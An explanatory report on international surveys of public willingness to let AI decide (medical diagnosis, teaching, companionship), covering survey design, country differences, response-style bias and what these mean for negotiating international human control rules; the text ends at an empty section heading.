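# Cross-national differences in willingness to let AI decide, and what they mean for international coordination

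## What it means to let AI decide, and how surveys ask about it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help to read medical scans, price insurance and pick job applicants for interview. Countries differ in how willing people are to let such systems make the decision instead of advising the person who makes it, and polling companies and universities have begun to measure these differences. Gallup, an American polling company, is asking people in more than 140 countries about AI in 2026. The results matter to hospitals and schools that want to adopt AI. They also matter to diplomats, because governments have started to discuss rules that would keep a person in charge of some AI systems in every country that signs.

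Delegation means handing a decision or a role to an AI system, rather than asking it for advice and then deciding for oneself. A single medical decision can illustrate the steps between the two.

### One diagnosis, four levels of human control

In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,500 Swiss residents in early 2022 and a new sample of similar size in mid-2023. They asked respondents which of four levels of human control would be best for each of seven decisions, including making a medical diagnosis, granting a loan and releasing a prisoner.

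At one end, only a human decides. A radiologist studies the scan and writes the diagnosis without AI. At the second level, a human decides with AI assistance. Software marks a shadow on the scan and estimates, say, an 80% chance of cancer. The radiologist considers that estimate but may reject it, and nothing happens to the patient until she decides. At the third level, the AI system makes the diagnosis, which goes into the patient's record and triggers the next tests unless a radiologist steps in. At the far end, the AI system decides and no one reviews the decision. Researchers often use "human in the loop" when the person makes the decision, as at the second level, and "human on the loop" when the person supervises a system that decides, as at the third.

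The third level covers a wide range of human control. Baumann and colleagues describe it at one point as AI decisions with possible human intervention, but the answer respondents saw was stricter: "a human should always check the decision and intervene if necessary". A radiologist who always checks has to look at every scan, while one who can intervene might monitor hundreds and open only the few that seem odd. Respondents who chose this answer may therefore have wanted much more human control than the short description suggests.

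Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question on a much larger scale in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*. They surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries during 2023, and asked who should make a diagnosis if AI and physicians were equally accurate. The table splits the answers by Global North and Global South, roughly the world's richer and poorer countries.

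| Who should make the diagnosis | All patients | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 6.6% | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Both together, physicians have the final say | 72.9% | 75.3% | 68.6% |
| Both together, with equal authority | 13.6% | 13.1% | 14.4% |
| Both together, AI has the final say | 2.5% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| AI alone | 4.4% | 2.6% | 7.7% |

Nearly three-quarters of the patients chose the equivalent of the second level of the Swiss scale. About 7% would give AI the last word, either by letting it work alone or by letting it overrule the physicians. That share is more than twice as high in the South (around 11%) as in the North (around 4.5%), but it is small in both. The "equal authority" answer has no counterpart on the Swiss scale. It is also hard to interpret, because authority only matters when the doctor and the AI disagree, and the answer doesn't specify who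 would prevail in that case.

### Trust, use, worry, fear and delegation

In the same survey, 57.6% of patients took a positive view of AI in medicine. A headline writer could accurately report that most patients welcome medical AI, and a reader could easily conclude that they would let it diagnose them. *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* found the same gap between approving of AI and letting it decide in a smaller study of 162 people attending for scans at one hospital network. Of these, 78% thought AI in healthcare would be useful, yet they strongly opposed autonomous AI decisions. Surveys on this subject measure at least five different attitudes and habits, and reports often treat them as one.

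Trust in AI is a stated willingness to rely on AI systems. Gallup measures a narrow form of it by asking whether people trust AI "to provide accurate information". In *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell notes that trust could also involve safety, fairness, privacy, or whether the system acts in a person's interests. The patient with the shadow on her lung might trust a chatbot to list every possible cause and still not want it to tell her which one she has.

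Use is a habit, so surveys can ask about it more concretely. In their second wave, Baumann and colleagues offered answers ranging from never having heard of ChatGPT to "I use ChatGPT regularly for private and/or professional purposes". But people who use AI don't always trust it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. According to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 66% used AI with some regularity and 46% were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth of respondents must have been using AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

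The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, measures feelings about AI in general by asking whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the United States in June 2026, 9% were more excited, 52% were more concerned and 37% felt both equally (Pew Research Center, 2026). Across 25 countries in 2025, the median share answering "equally" was 42%, the largest of the three medians (Pew Research Center, 2025).

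That middle answer matters because many people are both hopeful and worried about AI. Gallup first drafted a question that made people choose between "more hopeful" and "more worried", and tested it on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Many would not choose. According to Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, one Indian participant said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried", and a British participant worried about other people's jobs but not his or her own. Gallup replaced the question with separate yes-or-no items for each feeling. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, found that excitement and nervousness were almost level and that the same people often felt both. According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products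 rose from 55% to 59% between 2024 and 2025, while the share who said such products made them nervous also rose, to 52%. The level of worry in a survey therefore doesn't show, on its own, whether people are enthusiastic about AI.

In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues measured people's fear of AI in six occupations, including doctor, judge and journalist. They described each occupation and asked, "To what extent are you afraid of AI being…?" People answered from 0 (not at all afraid) to 100 (extremely afraid). The question puts AI in the whole role, which is close to the far end of the Swiss scale, but it measures fear rather than whether someone would refuse an AI doctor.

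Only the fifth kind of question is about handing something over to AI. In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 30,994 people in 35 countries to four statements, including "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor". Respondents could agree or disagree, strongly or somewhat, but had no neutral option. Yankouskaya and colleagues argue that delegation goes beyond acceptance because it means giving up authority, and that someone can agree that a machine is competent and still refuse to have it as a doctor or a teacher.

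Their own statements do not all meet that standard. The items on doctors and schoolteachers are worded "I would let", while the other two are worded "I would use" and cover a chatbot for talking through a minor mental health problem and a companion "to support me in day-to-day tasks". Yankouskaya and colleagues found that people were most willing to accept the companion, followed by the mental health adviser, the teacher and the doctor. Some of that order may reflect the wording, since using a helper means giving up much less control than letting someone diagnose you. The doctor item also doesn't specify whether a human would check the diagnosis, so two people who agree with it may have different levels of control in mind.

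Suppose a bookkeeper uses a chatbot every day at work, finds its answers accurate and expects to lose her job to it within a few years. She would score high on use, on trust as Gallup measures it, and on worry. She may have little fear of an AI doctor but still refuse a diagnosis from one because she wants a person to be accountable for mistakes. Her father, who has never used a chatbot and lives four hours from the nearest clinic, might agree to the AI doctor immediately.

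People like these two are probably not typical. In Gallup's first results from 37 countries, those who used AI more generally trusted it more and felt better about it, though Diego-Rosell told Gault that Gallup cannot tell which causes which. The connection is loose enough that the overall picture can depend on which question is asked. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026) reported pessimism about jobs and inequality across 37 countries on 17 September 2026. Five days later, Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern, also across 37 countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) noted that positive feelings led negative ones in 34 of them. Both findings can be true, because people can expect job losses and still feel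 good about AI. Gallup's questions cover awareness, use, feelings, expected impact and trust, but not delegation.

People may also picture different things when they hear "AI". Gallup's test participants mostly thought of chatbots, and an abstract definition confused them, so the final questionnaire names familiar tools and tasks. Baumann and colleagues gave respondents a list of examples, from voice assistants to facial recognition, and told them not to consider robots from films. Dong and colleagues showed a one-minute video. When asked about an "AI doctor", one respondent may imagine a chatbot reading her scan and another may imagine software built for the purpose, so they are answering different questions.

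### What each kind of evidence can establish

Face-to-face and telephone surveys can reach people who are never online. When interviewers pick households or phone numbers at random, the results can estimate what share of all adults in a country would give a certain answer. But Gallup asks its questions on AI attitudes only of adults who have heard of AI, so its percentages on those questions describe only that group. Where awareness is low, that group could be quite different from the rest of the country.

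Online panels are pools of people whom companies recruit to answer surveys over the internet. They are cheap and quick, which is why much of the research on delegation and fear relies on them. Dong and colleagues recruited 500 people in each of 20 countries through a panel company, matched each sample to the country by age and sex, and excluded anyone who failed an attention check. The survey behind *Who lets AI take over?* covered only adults who use the internet. Such data are useful for studying how answers to different questions are related, for instance whether people who trust online information are also more willing to accept an AI doctor. They are less reliable for estimating opinion in a whole country, especially where many people are offline.

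The hospital survey by Busch and colleagues belongs to neither type. Staff handed out questionnaires and displayed them in waiting rooms, and people chose whether to fill one in, so the results cannot be generalised to national publics with any confidence. The survey does record the opinions of people who were at a hospital for treatment or tests, and for whom the choice of who makes the diagnosis was less remote than for most panel members.

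Survey experiments can show what changes people's answers. Researchers write a short scenario, change one detail at random and compare the groups. *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) varied eight details at once, with two versions of each, including the disease (leukaemia or sleep apnoea). This made 256 possible scenarios, with only about ten of the 2,675 responses for each, but the analysis can pool responses across scenarios. Around half of all respondents read about leukaemia and half about sleep apnoea, whatever the other details were. Because the disease was assigned at random, a clear difference between the halves is an effect of the disease. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* reports an experiment by Chen and Cui with 1,762 American adults, in which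 describing a physician as using AI lowered both trust and the intention to seek care. So even the second of the four levels, where the doctor keeps the decision, put some people off.

A few studies observe what people do instead of asking what they would do. Longoni and colleagues offered participants a free diagnosis of their stress levels; 40% signed up when a human was to provide it and 26% when a computer was, although both groups read the same information about accuracy. In economic games played for real money, players choose whether to hand a decision to an algorithm. Studies like these can show whether people do what they say they would, at least when the stakes are small. Running them in many countries is expensive, and even a well-designed experiment in one country cannot show whether the effect would be the same in another.

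### Why the question reaches diplomacy

A hospital can choose its own level of human control, and a national parliament can set one for all the country's hospitals. An international human control requirement, meaning a rule that a person must approve, supervise or be able to stop what an AI system does, would set a minimum for every country that joined. Requiring a person to approve each decision would forbid the third and fourth levels, while requiring only that a person be able to stop the system would forbid just the fourth. The European Union's AI Act, which requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems while they are in use, could be read either way.

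People in the countries concerned may not want the same minimum. A government gives up little by promising to involve a doctor in every diagnosis if its voters want that. But if doctors are scarce and people would accept a machine's diagnosis, the same promise could leave some patients with no diagnosis, and a government might hesitate to sign it or might sign and not enforce it. Weapons, courts and public administration raise the same problem with different stakes. How serious the problem is depends first on whether national publics differ as much as the surveys suggest.

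## The case that national publics differ widely

The case that national publics differ widely starts with Yankouskaya and colleagues, because they asked people in 35 countries about delegation itself. The share of respondents who would let an AI doctor diagnose them ranged from 25.6% in the least open country to 71.3% in the most open. Four other large surveys show that trust, excitement and worry about AI also vary a good deal between countries, and they place many of the same countries at the same ends of the scale.

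### Four roles in 35 countries

The answers come from the Global Digital Wellbeing Survey of 2023, which Ithra, a cultural centre in Saudi Arabia, ran with the consultancy PSB Insights. About 35,000 internet users answered online between 26 July and 29 August 2023, some eight months after ChatGPT came out. Translators put the questions into local languages and back again as a check. Yankouskaya and colleagues dropped 4,024 people who completed less than half of the survey, which left 30,994, or nearly 900 per country on average. They weighted the answers to match each country's population and counted people as willing if they agreed somewhat or strongly with a statement.

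| Role | Statement | Average of 35 countries | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | "I would use an AI generated companion", for support with daily tasks | 75.7% | 50.8% | 89.2% |
| Mental-health adviser | "I would use an AI provided service such as a chatbot", for talking about "a minor mental health challenge" | 60.6% | 33.0% | 85.9% |
| Teacher | "I would let my child be taught by an AI generated school teacher" | 49.8% | 24.9% | 77.4% |
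| Doctor | "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor" | 45.3% | 25.6% | 71.3% |

Three of the four AI roles have majority support in some countries but not in others. In the country most willing to accept AI teachers, more than three-quarters of respondents would let one teach their child, while in the least willing country about three-quarters would not. A parliament would care more about this difference than about one between 60% and 80%, because it changes which answer has the majority. Only the AI companion has majority support in every country, and in the least willing country that majority is slim.

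The gaps between countries are also large compared with the gaps between roles. On average, willingness was about 30 points higher for an AI companion than for an AI doctor, as one would expect given that a doctor's mistakes can be more serious. But willingness to accept an AI doctor differed by 46 points between the most and least willing countries. Acceptance of an AI doctor in the most willing country (71.3%) was higher than acceptance of an AI companion in the least willing country (50.8%).

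People who accepted AI in one role also tended to accept it in the others. Yankouskaya and colleagues tested whether a single underlying willingness to delegate could explain the correlation among the four answers. It fitted the data well, and all four answers contributed about equally, which makes it less likely that the national differences come from one oddly worded statement. However, a habit of agreeing with any survey statement would also make the four answers correlate.

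These percentages do not show how many people would prefer an AI doctor to a human one. In the hospital survey by Busch and colleagues, patients could choose a physician working with AI, and only about 7% chose to let AI make the final decision. The statement about an AI-generated doctor offered no such alternative, so people who agreed with it may have been comparing an AI doctor with a long wait, or thinking of it as a second opinion. The level of support therefore depends heavily on the alternatives offered. The direction of the difference between countries seems more consistent, because patients in the Global South were more than twice as likely as those in the North to let AI make the final decision.

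### What remains after adjusting for individual traits

One obvious reply is that the countries differ only because different kinds of people answered in each. Suppose that respondents in Egypt were more optimistic than those in France and more inclined to believe what they read online, and that optimistic, trusting people accept AI doctors wherever they live. The gap between the two countries would then come from Egypt having more such respondents, and an optimistic, trusting French respondent would answer just as a similar Egyptian one did.

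Yankouskaya and colleagues checked this with a multilevel regression, a model that estimates the effect of personal traits and the effect of living in a particular country at the same time. In simplified form it is:

log-odds of agreeing = role + individual traits + country + person

The odds of agreeing are the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of disagreeing, so a 75% chance means odds of three to one. The model adds up each influence on the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every predicted chance between 0% and 100%. The individual traits are gender, trust in online information, optimism about one's future, satisfaction with life, anxiety and loneliness. The "person" term accounts for each respondent answering four times and for some people tending to say yes more than others. The country term measures how far a country is above or below the average after adjusting for the six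 traits.

Adding the traits cut the variance between countries from 0.75 to 0.54 on the log-odds scale, a fall of about 28%. If the reply were right, the variance would have fallen to almost nothing. The remaining variance corresponds to a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 0.74. Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing in an average country would therefore have about a 68% chance in a country one standard deviation above the average and about a 32% chance in a country one below.

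Yankouskaya and colleagues also compared the countries directly by predicting the willingness of a man in each country with average scores on every other trait. The difference between the highest and lowest countries was nearly 30 percentage points. Trust in online information, the strongest individual trait, had an effect of similar size. A respondent with fairly low trust had a 30.4% chance of accepting an AI doctor, and one with fairly high trust had a 54.5% chance, a difference of 24 points. The gap between men and women on the same question was 14.5 points. Country therefore predicts willingness to delegate at least as well as trust in online information does, and much better than gender.

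Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China are at the high end of these adjusted figures. Mexico, Brazil and South Korea are in the middle, and France, Sweden and the United Kingdom are at the low end.

The 30-point gap may understate how much countries matter. People's trust in online information probably depends partly on where they live, for example on the quality of local news sites and whether the government censors them. Holding trust constant removes that part of the national difference. But the model did not include education, employment or religiosity, so some of the gap could still come from who answered the survey in each country.

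### Trust and feelings in four more surveys

*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It compares advanced and emerging economies, as classified by the International Monetary Fund. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Regular use of AI was also more common in emerging economies (80% against 58%). Half of people there thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, while in advanced economies 38% thought so and 37% thought the risks were greater. The differences between the two groups remained after the researchers controlled for age and education.

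This survey measured something short of willingness to let AI decide. Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one of four kinds of AI and described it before asking questions. The healthcare AI was described as informing decisions about diagnosis and treatment, and the human resources AI as informing decisions about hiring and promotion. Respondents in those two groups were therefore judging AI as an adviser, much like the second level of the Swiss scale. The 18-point gap in trust shows that people in emerging economies are more willing to rely on AI advice, and is consistent with their also being more willing to let AI decide.

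The Ipsos AI Monitor, run every year since 2022, found in 2026 that people in Asia and Latin America were more likely than others to think that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks and to feel excited about them. People in Europe and North America were more likely to feel nervous.

Pew's 2026 survey found that "concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries" (Lippert and co-authors). Pew questioned more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Across those countries, a median of 37% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and a median of 41% were equally concerned and excited. People in richer countries were generally more worried that AI would widen economic inequality. In Australia, South Korea and the United States, about seven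 in ten adults or more expected AI to lead to job losses over the next two decades.

Pew Research Center's 2025 results show differences between countries that a median doesn't show. About half of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with only 16% in South Korea. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) put the figure for India at 19%. Enthusiasm varied much less. No more than three in ten adults were mainly excited in any of the 25 countries, so people in the countries with little concern mostly had mixed feelings.

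Most countries appear more optimistic about AI in Gallup's survey for Microsoft than in Pew's, but they still differ from one another. Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) reported that Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries between April and July. The set differs from Pew's 37 because Gallup has yet to publish results for India, Australia or Malaysia. Among adults who had heard of AI, majorities in 25 countries expected it to improve their daily lives, according to Chalfant. Majorities in only 18 expected it to benefit their country.

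Only the United States, Egypt and Palestine had publics with more negative than positive feelings about AI, Gault reported. The Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all ranked near the top for worry. Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell told Gault that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon", and Gallup called it the "Paradox of the Worried West" because people in Western countries use AI a lot. Even among daily users in the United States, 68% were worried, Begeek reported.

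### Where the surveys agree

These surveys have different sponsors, methods and questions, so their agreement is more convincing than agreement among five rounds of the same survey would be.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Coverage | Mode | Sponsor | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yankouskaya and colleagues | July to August 2023 | 35 countries | Online | Ithra | Willingness to delegate four roles |
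| Gillespie and colleagues | November 2024 to January 2025 | 47 countries | Online | KPMG and the University of Melbourne | Willingness to trust AI |
| Ipsos | 2026 | 32 countries | Mainly online | Ipsos | Excitement, nervousness, benefits and drawbacks |
| Pew | February to June 2026 | 37 countries | Mainly telephone and in person | Pew | Concern and excitement |
| Gallup | April to July 2026 | 37 countries | Mainly telephone and in person | Microsoft | Feelings, expected impact, trust in accuracy |

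Sponsors' interests probably don't explain the differences between countries. Microsoft sells AI and KPMG advises companies on adopting it, so both may prefer favourable results. The organisation behind the delegation survey is based in Saudi Arabia, which ranks near the top of that survey. A sponsor's interest could make the whole world look keener on AI than it is, but it is unlikely to make Nigeria look keen and the Netherlands worried. Pew, which has no AI product to sell, also finds more concern in rich countries than in middle-income ones.

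Some countries also fall at the same end of different surveys. Gillespie and colleagues identified six emerging economies (China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) where people were positive about AI across their questions. These six include all four countries that Yankouskaya and colleagues named at the high end for willingness to delegate, although the two teams asked different questions more than a year apart. At the other end, the United Kingdom was among the least willing to delegate in 2023 and among the most worried in Gallup's survey three years later.

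There is evidence that question wording does not change the overall result in the United States. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys that asked Americans about AI in different ways. Wording affected the size of the shares, and many people chose a middle answer when a survey offered one, but every survey found more negative views than positive ones. Few other countries have been polled so often, so it is harder to say whether their overall results depend on wording.

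GZERO Media (2026) reported another poll in June, which asked whether AI would make society better or worse. The United States and Canada had the highest net share of negative views, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most positive. With some exceptions, people in China, India and the Gulf are fairly open to AI in these surveys and people in North America and north-western Europe are fairly wary of it, whether the question is about a doctor, trust or the future of society.

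### Splits inside regions

Among the advanced economies, Gillespie and colleagues found comparatively high levels of use, trust and acceptance in Israel, Norway, Singapore, Switzerland and Latvia, so neither "East and West" nor "rich and poor" describes the pattern well. Norway's result is striking because Sweden, its neighbour and in many ways its closest match, is among the countries least willing to delegate. The two results come from different surveys with different questions, so they can't show the size of any gap between the two countries, but they do suggest that diplomats shouldn't assume a common Nordic view of AI.

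A nine-country poll by YouGov, a British polling company, found another divide within the West, with people in English-speaking countries more negative about AI than people in Western Europe. Gallup's list of worried countries looks similar. Of the six countries that Diego-Rosell named alongside the United States, all but the Netherlands have English as an official language or, in practice, the main one. But he had not yet seen results for Germany or France, and those could make English-speaking countries less dominant on the list. In the poll that GZERO Media reported, France was much less negative than the United States and Canada but still among the most negative countries, at or near the level of its English-speaking neighbours.

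The two groups of Western countries, the English-speaking countries and Western Europe, agree on some questions. When Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether the potential benefits of AI outweigh its environmental costs, 49% thought so and 39% did not. People in both Western groups were more likely than others to disagree. The English language cannot itself explain the attitudes of the English-speaking group, since English is also an official language in Nigeria and Singapore, where people are among the more positive about AI.

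South Korea fits none of the simple contrasts, and a single score for "attitudes to AI" would hide its mix of views. It is rich, and in 2025 it had the smallest share of people mainly concerned about AI of any country in Pew's survey. A year later it was one of the three countries that stood out for expecting job losses. It is also in the middle group on delegation, well behind China. Koreans may expect AI to take jobs but see no reason for alarm in daily life, while still being less willing than the Chinese to let it teach or diagnose.

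Latin America looks positive as a region in the Ipsos results, but Brazil and Mexico were only in the middle on delegation. Brazil's position also depends on the question. About half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited about AI in Pew's 2025 survey, as many as in Italy or Greece, yet Brazil was among the most positive countries on whether AI would make society better. The same people may expect AI to do good on the whole and still feel uneasy about having more of it around them.

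Egypt is the hardest country to place in a single ranking. Its respondents were among the most willing to delegate in 2023, and among the most trusting and accepting in the Melbourne survey a little over a year later. In 2026, it was one of three countries where Gallup found more negative feelings than positive ones. Diego-Rosell suggested to Gault that people who already live with a lot of stress may carry it over into their feelings about AI, but said Gallup's data can't separate the two. The surveys also reached different people, since the first two were online and Gallup's was not. People can also feel uneasy about AI and still be willing to delegate to it.

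These exceptions are consistent with the case that publics differ widely, and to some extent they strengthen it. If neighbours such as Norway and Sweden differ, and rich Asian countries differ from one another, then negotiators can't reduce the problem to two blocs with one compromise between them. But the exceptions also weaken any claim to know exactly where a given country stands. It seems fairly safe to say that the Chinese public is more willing than the French to let AI decide, but not to rank Brazil against Mexico, since their order might depend on the survey question.

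### Whether the gap is widening

GZERO Media wrote in June of "a growing gap between countries". A single poll can show that a gap exists, but pollsters have to ask the same question in the same countries at least twice to show that it is growing. Yankouskaya and colleagues analysed only one year of data, and Gallup's global survey is still in its first round. Differences between their results would mostly reflect the different questions they asked.

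Pew's surveys of Americans provide the longest run of figures on an identical question. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 37% were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 38% in 2022. That share jumped to 52% in 2023, around the time ChatGPT appeared, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The share who were mainly excited fell more gradually, from 18% in 2021 to 15% in 2022, 10% in 2023 and 9% in 2026.

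Ipsos found the same timing on a much wider scale. Attitudes changed suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 surveys and have changed little since. The divide that "deepens" in the title of its 2026 report is between excitement and nervousness, not between countries.

Pew's international figures are more recent but cover only two years. The median share of people mainly concerned was 34% across 25 countries in 2025 and 37% across 37 countries in 2026. Because the set of countries changed, the median could have risen without anyone changing their mind. Pew reports that concern is growing "in some places".

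On this evidence, the gap in concern between the United States and the more relaxed countries may well have grown in 2022 and 2023, when American concern rose by 14 points. There is no good evidence that it has kept growing since. Rising concern in some places would move publics further apart if it is happening in countries that were already worried, such as Italy or Australia, and closer together if it is happening in South Korea or India.

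## The case that country rankings are unreliable

Dong and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people in 20 countries and found that those in India and Saudi Arabia were among the most afraid of AI taking over human jobs. Yet both countries also rank near the top for willingness to let AI take over such jobs. Perhaps people there are both willing and afraid, in which case a country's rank depends heavily on what the pollster asks. Or the answers may partly reflect how people in different countries fill in questionnaires, which would make both rankings unreliable guides to what people want.

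### Fear of AI in six occupations

Dong and colleagues wanted to predict how much people would fear AI in a given job. They reasoned that people have a rough idea of which human qualities a job needs, and fear AI in that job to the extent that they think AI lacks those qualities. Someone who thinks a good doctor must be sincere, and that no machine can be, should fear an AI doctor more than someone who cares only about competence.

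Respondents first rated, from 0 to 100, how much a good doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist should have each of eight traits: warmth, sincerity, tolerance, fairness, competence, determination, intelligence and imagination. After watching a short video about AI, they rated how much of each trait AI could have "at its full potential". Then they rated their fear of AI in each job.

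Dong and colleagues used the trait ratings to calculate a match score for each respondent and each job. The score is how many of the eight traits the respondent thought AI could have to at least the level the job required. A higher score should go with less fear. Suppose a woman in Lagos thinks a doctor needs 90 points of sincerity and AI could reach 40, but that a doctor needs 85 points of competence and AI could reach 85. Of these two traits, only competence adds a point to her score for doctors.

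Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States (all above 64) and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China (all below 53). In all 20 countries, people feared AI judges most or second-most, and in 17 they feared AI journalists least or second-least. People also feared AI judges much more than the match score predicted, so they seem to have objections that the eight traits don't cover. Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* presented the national differences as a sign of cultural influence, but fear did not correlate significantly with any national index that Dong and colleagues tried.

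Samples of 500 people per country would differ somewhat by chance alone. To estimate how much, Dong and colleagues created 20 artificial countries by drawing answers at random from the whole survey, ignoring nationality. The variance between the artificial countries ranged from 1.0 to 4.2, depending on the job, while the variance between the real ones ranged from 13.2 to 37.1. Chance therefore can't explain the real differences. But even the largest variance corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and the test doesn't rule out that people in some countries habitually choose slightly higher numbers.

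The match score predicts fear much better for group averages than for individuals. Across individuals, it accounted for less than half of one percent of the variation in fear (an R-squared of 0.004), and each extra trait that AI matched went with about one point less fear. When Dong and colleagues averaged the answers by country and job, which left 120 averages, the R-squared rose to 0.40. It rose partly because averaging cancels out most of the differences between individuals. Differences between jobs also contributed, since the R-squared fell to 0.15 when the model allowed each job its own level of fear.

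The contrast shows the risk of using national averages to draw conclusions about individuals, an error known as the ecological fallacy. A health ministry might notice that fear is lower in countries with higher match scores, and pay for a campaign to persuade patients that AI can be sincere. The individual results suggest that a persuaded patient's fear would fall by about one point out of 100, and even that assumes her belief was causing her fear. Dong and colleagues preregistered the individual analysis, but their analysis of country averages was exploratory. Within China, Japan and Turkey, people did not fear AI less in the jobs with higher match scores.

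### Three rankings side by side

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) gives a third ranking, from Pew's survey of 25 countries. The table compares this ranking with the other two for eight countries.

| Country | Willingness to delegate (Yankouskaya and colleagues) | Fear of AI in six jobs (Dong and colleagues) | More concerned than excited about AI (Poushter and colleagues) |
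|---|---|---|---|
| India | High | One of the three highest | 19% |
| Saudi Arabia | High | One of the three highest | Not surveyed |
| China | High | One of the three lowest | Not surveyed |
| South Korea | Middle | In between | 16% |
| Brazil | Middle | In between | 48% |
| Mexico | Middle | In between | 35% |
| France | Low | In between | 35% |
| United Kingdom | Low | In between | 39% |

Among the countries most and least willing to let AI decide, only China has the level of fear expected if fear were simply the opposite of willingness. India and Saudi Arabia are more fearful than their high willingness would suggest, and France and the United Kingdom are less fearful than their low willingness would. India is the hardest to explain, because it ranks near the top for fear but has the second-lowest level of concern among Pew's 25 countries.

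The rankings agree on some countries. The United States is near the top for both fear and concern (50%, the same as Italy). Turkey (26%) and Japan (28%) are fairly low on both.

Japan's rank seems to depend on what a survey asks. In an earlier 17-country study by the University of Queensland and KPMG, from the team that later ran the Melbourne survey, Japanese respondents were among the least willing to trust AI. So they seem neither to fear AI much nor to trust it much. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reported answers from 29 countries in the International Social Survey Programme, in which research institutes around the world ask the same questions. People in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than others with driverless cars and with robots performing surgery.

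### Different questions and different habits of answering

The surveys may conflict because they asked about different things. People can fear AI and still accept its use. Indians, for example, may want access to an AI doctor and also worry about what it might get wrong. Ipsos found that the same people are often both excited and nervous about AI. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that asking only about fear may have primed negative feelings and raised the scores. This effect may have been stronger in some countries than in others.

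A country's relative position can change from one question to the next even within a single survey. Bautista and colleagues found that Americans were more concerned than the international average about driverless cars and job losses, but close to the average on robotic surgery.

The other explanation is response style, a habit of answering in a certain way whatever the question. Suppose that people in countries A and B have exactly the same opinions, and 40% would accept an AI doctor while 50% are afraid of one. Everyone in A answers accurately. In B, one person in five agrees with every statement and the rest answer accurately. A survey would produce these results:

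| Statement | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| "I would accept an AI doctor" | 40% | 52% |
| "I am afraid of AI doctors" | 50% | 60% |
| "I would refuse an AI doctor" | 60% | 68% |

Country B appears both more trusting and more fearful than A, much like India and Saudi Arabia in the real surveys, even though opinion in A and B is identical. A pollster could detect the problem from the last row. In B, the shares who would accept and who would refuse add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The four statements that Yankouskaya and colleagues analysed all begin with "I would", and none is reverse-worded, as the statement about refusing is.

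On a scale from 0 to 100, the equivalent habit is choosing high or extreme numbers. Dong and colleagues cite Harzing's 26-country study of response styles (2006) and note that other researchers can convert their fear scores into ranks to look for such habits. Their own results contain weak evidence of one. In a model that included the match score and both sets of trait ratings, people who rated AI's potential higher reported slightly more fear, although the theory predicts less. People who set higher requirements for the job also reported slightly more fear. A habit of choosing high numbers would produce this result, but so would a belief that more capable machines are more frightening.

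Response style can't explain everything, because Chinese respondents report high willingness to let AI decide but low fear. If they were just agreeing with more statements and choosing higher numbers, both figures would be high.

This problem affects Pew's question less, because respondents must choose between being more concerned, more excited or equally both, and so cannot agree with all three. Indians express little concern on this question, which suggests that some of India's high fear score comes from the wording or the scale that Dong and colleagues used. But Pew's figure for India has its own weakness, since about a quarter of Indian respondents gave no answer and only 46% had heard or read anything about AI. Among those who answered, about 26% were more concerned than excited, which is still only half the American figure.

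When a survey offers a middle answer, a country's ranking can also depend on how readily people there choose it. In South Korea 61% of people chose "equally concerned and excited", as did 55% in Japan, compared with 34% in Israel and 35% in Turkey. South Korea could therefore rank as the least concerned country partly because people there prefer middle answers.

### How much variation lies between countries

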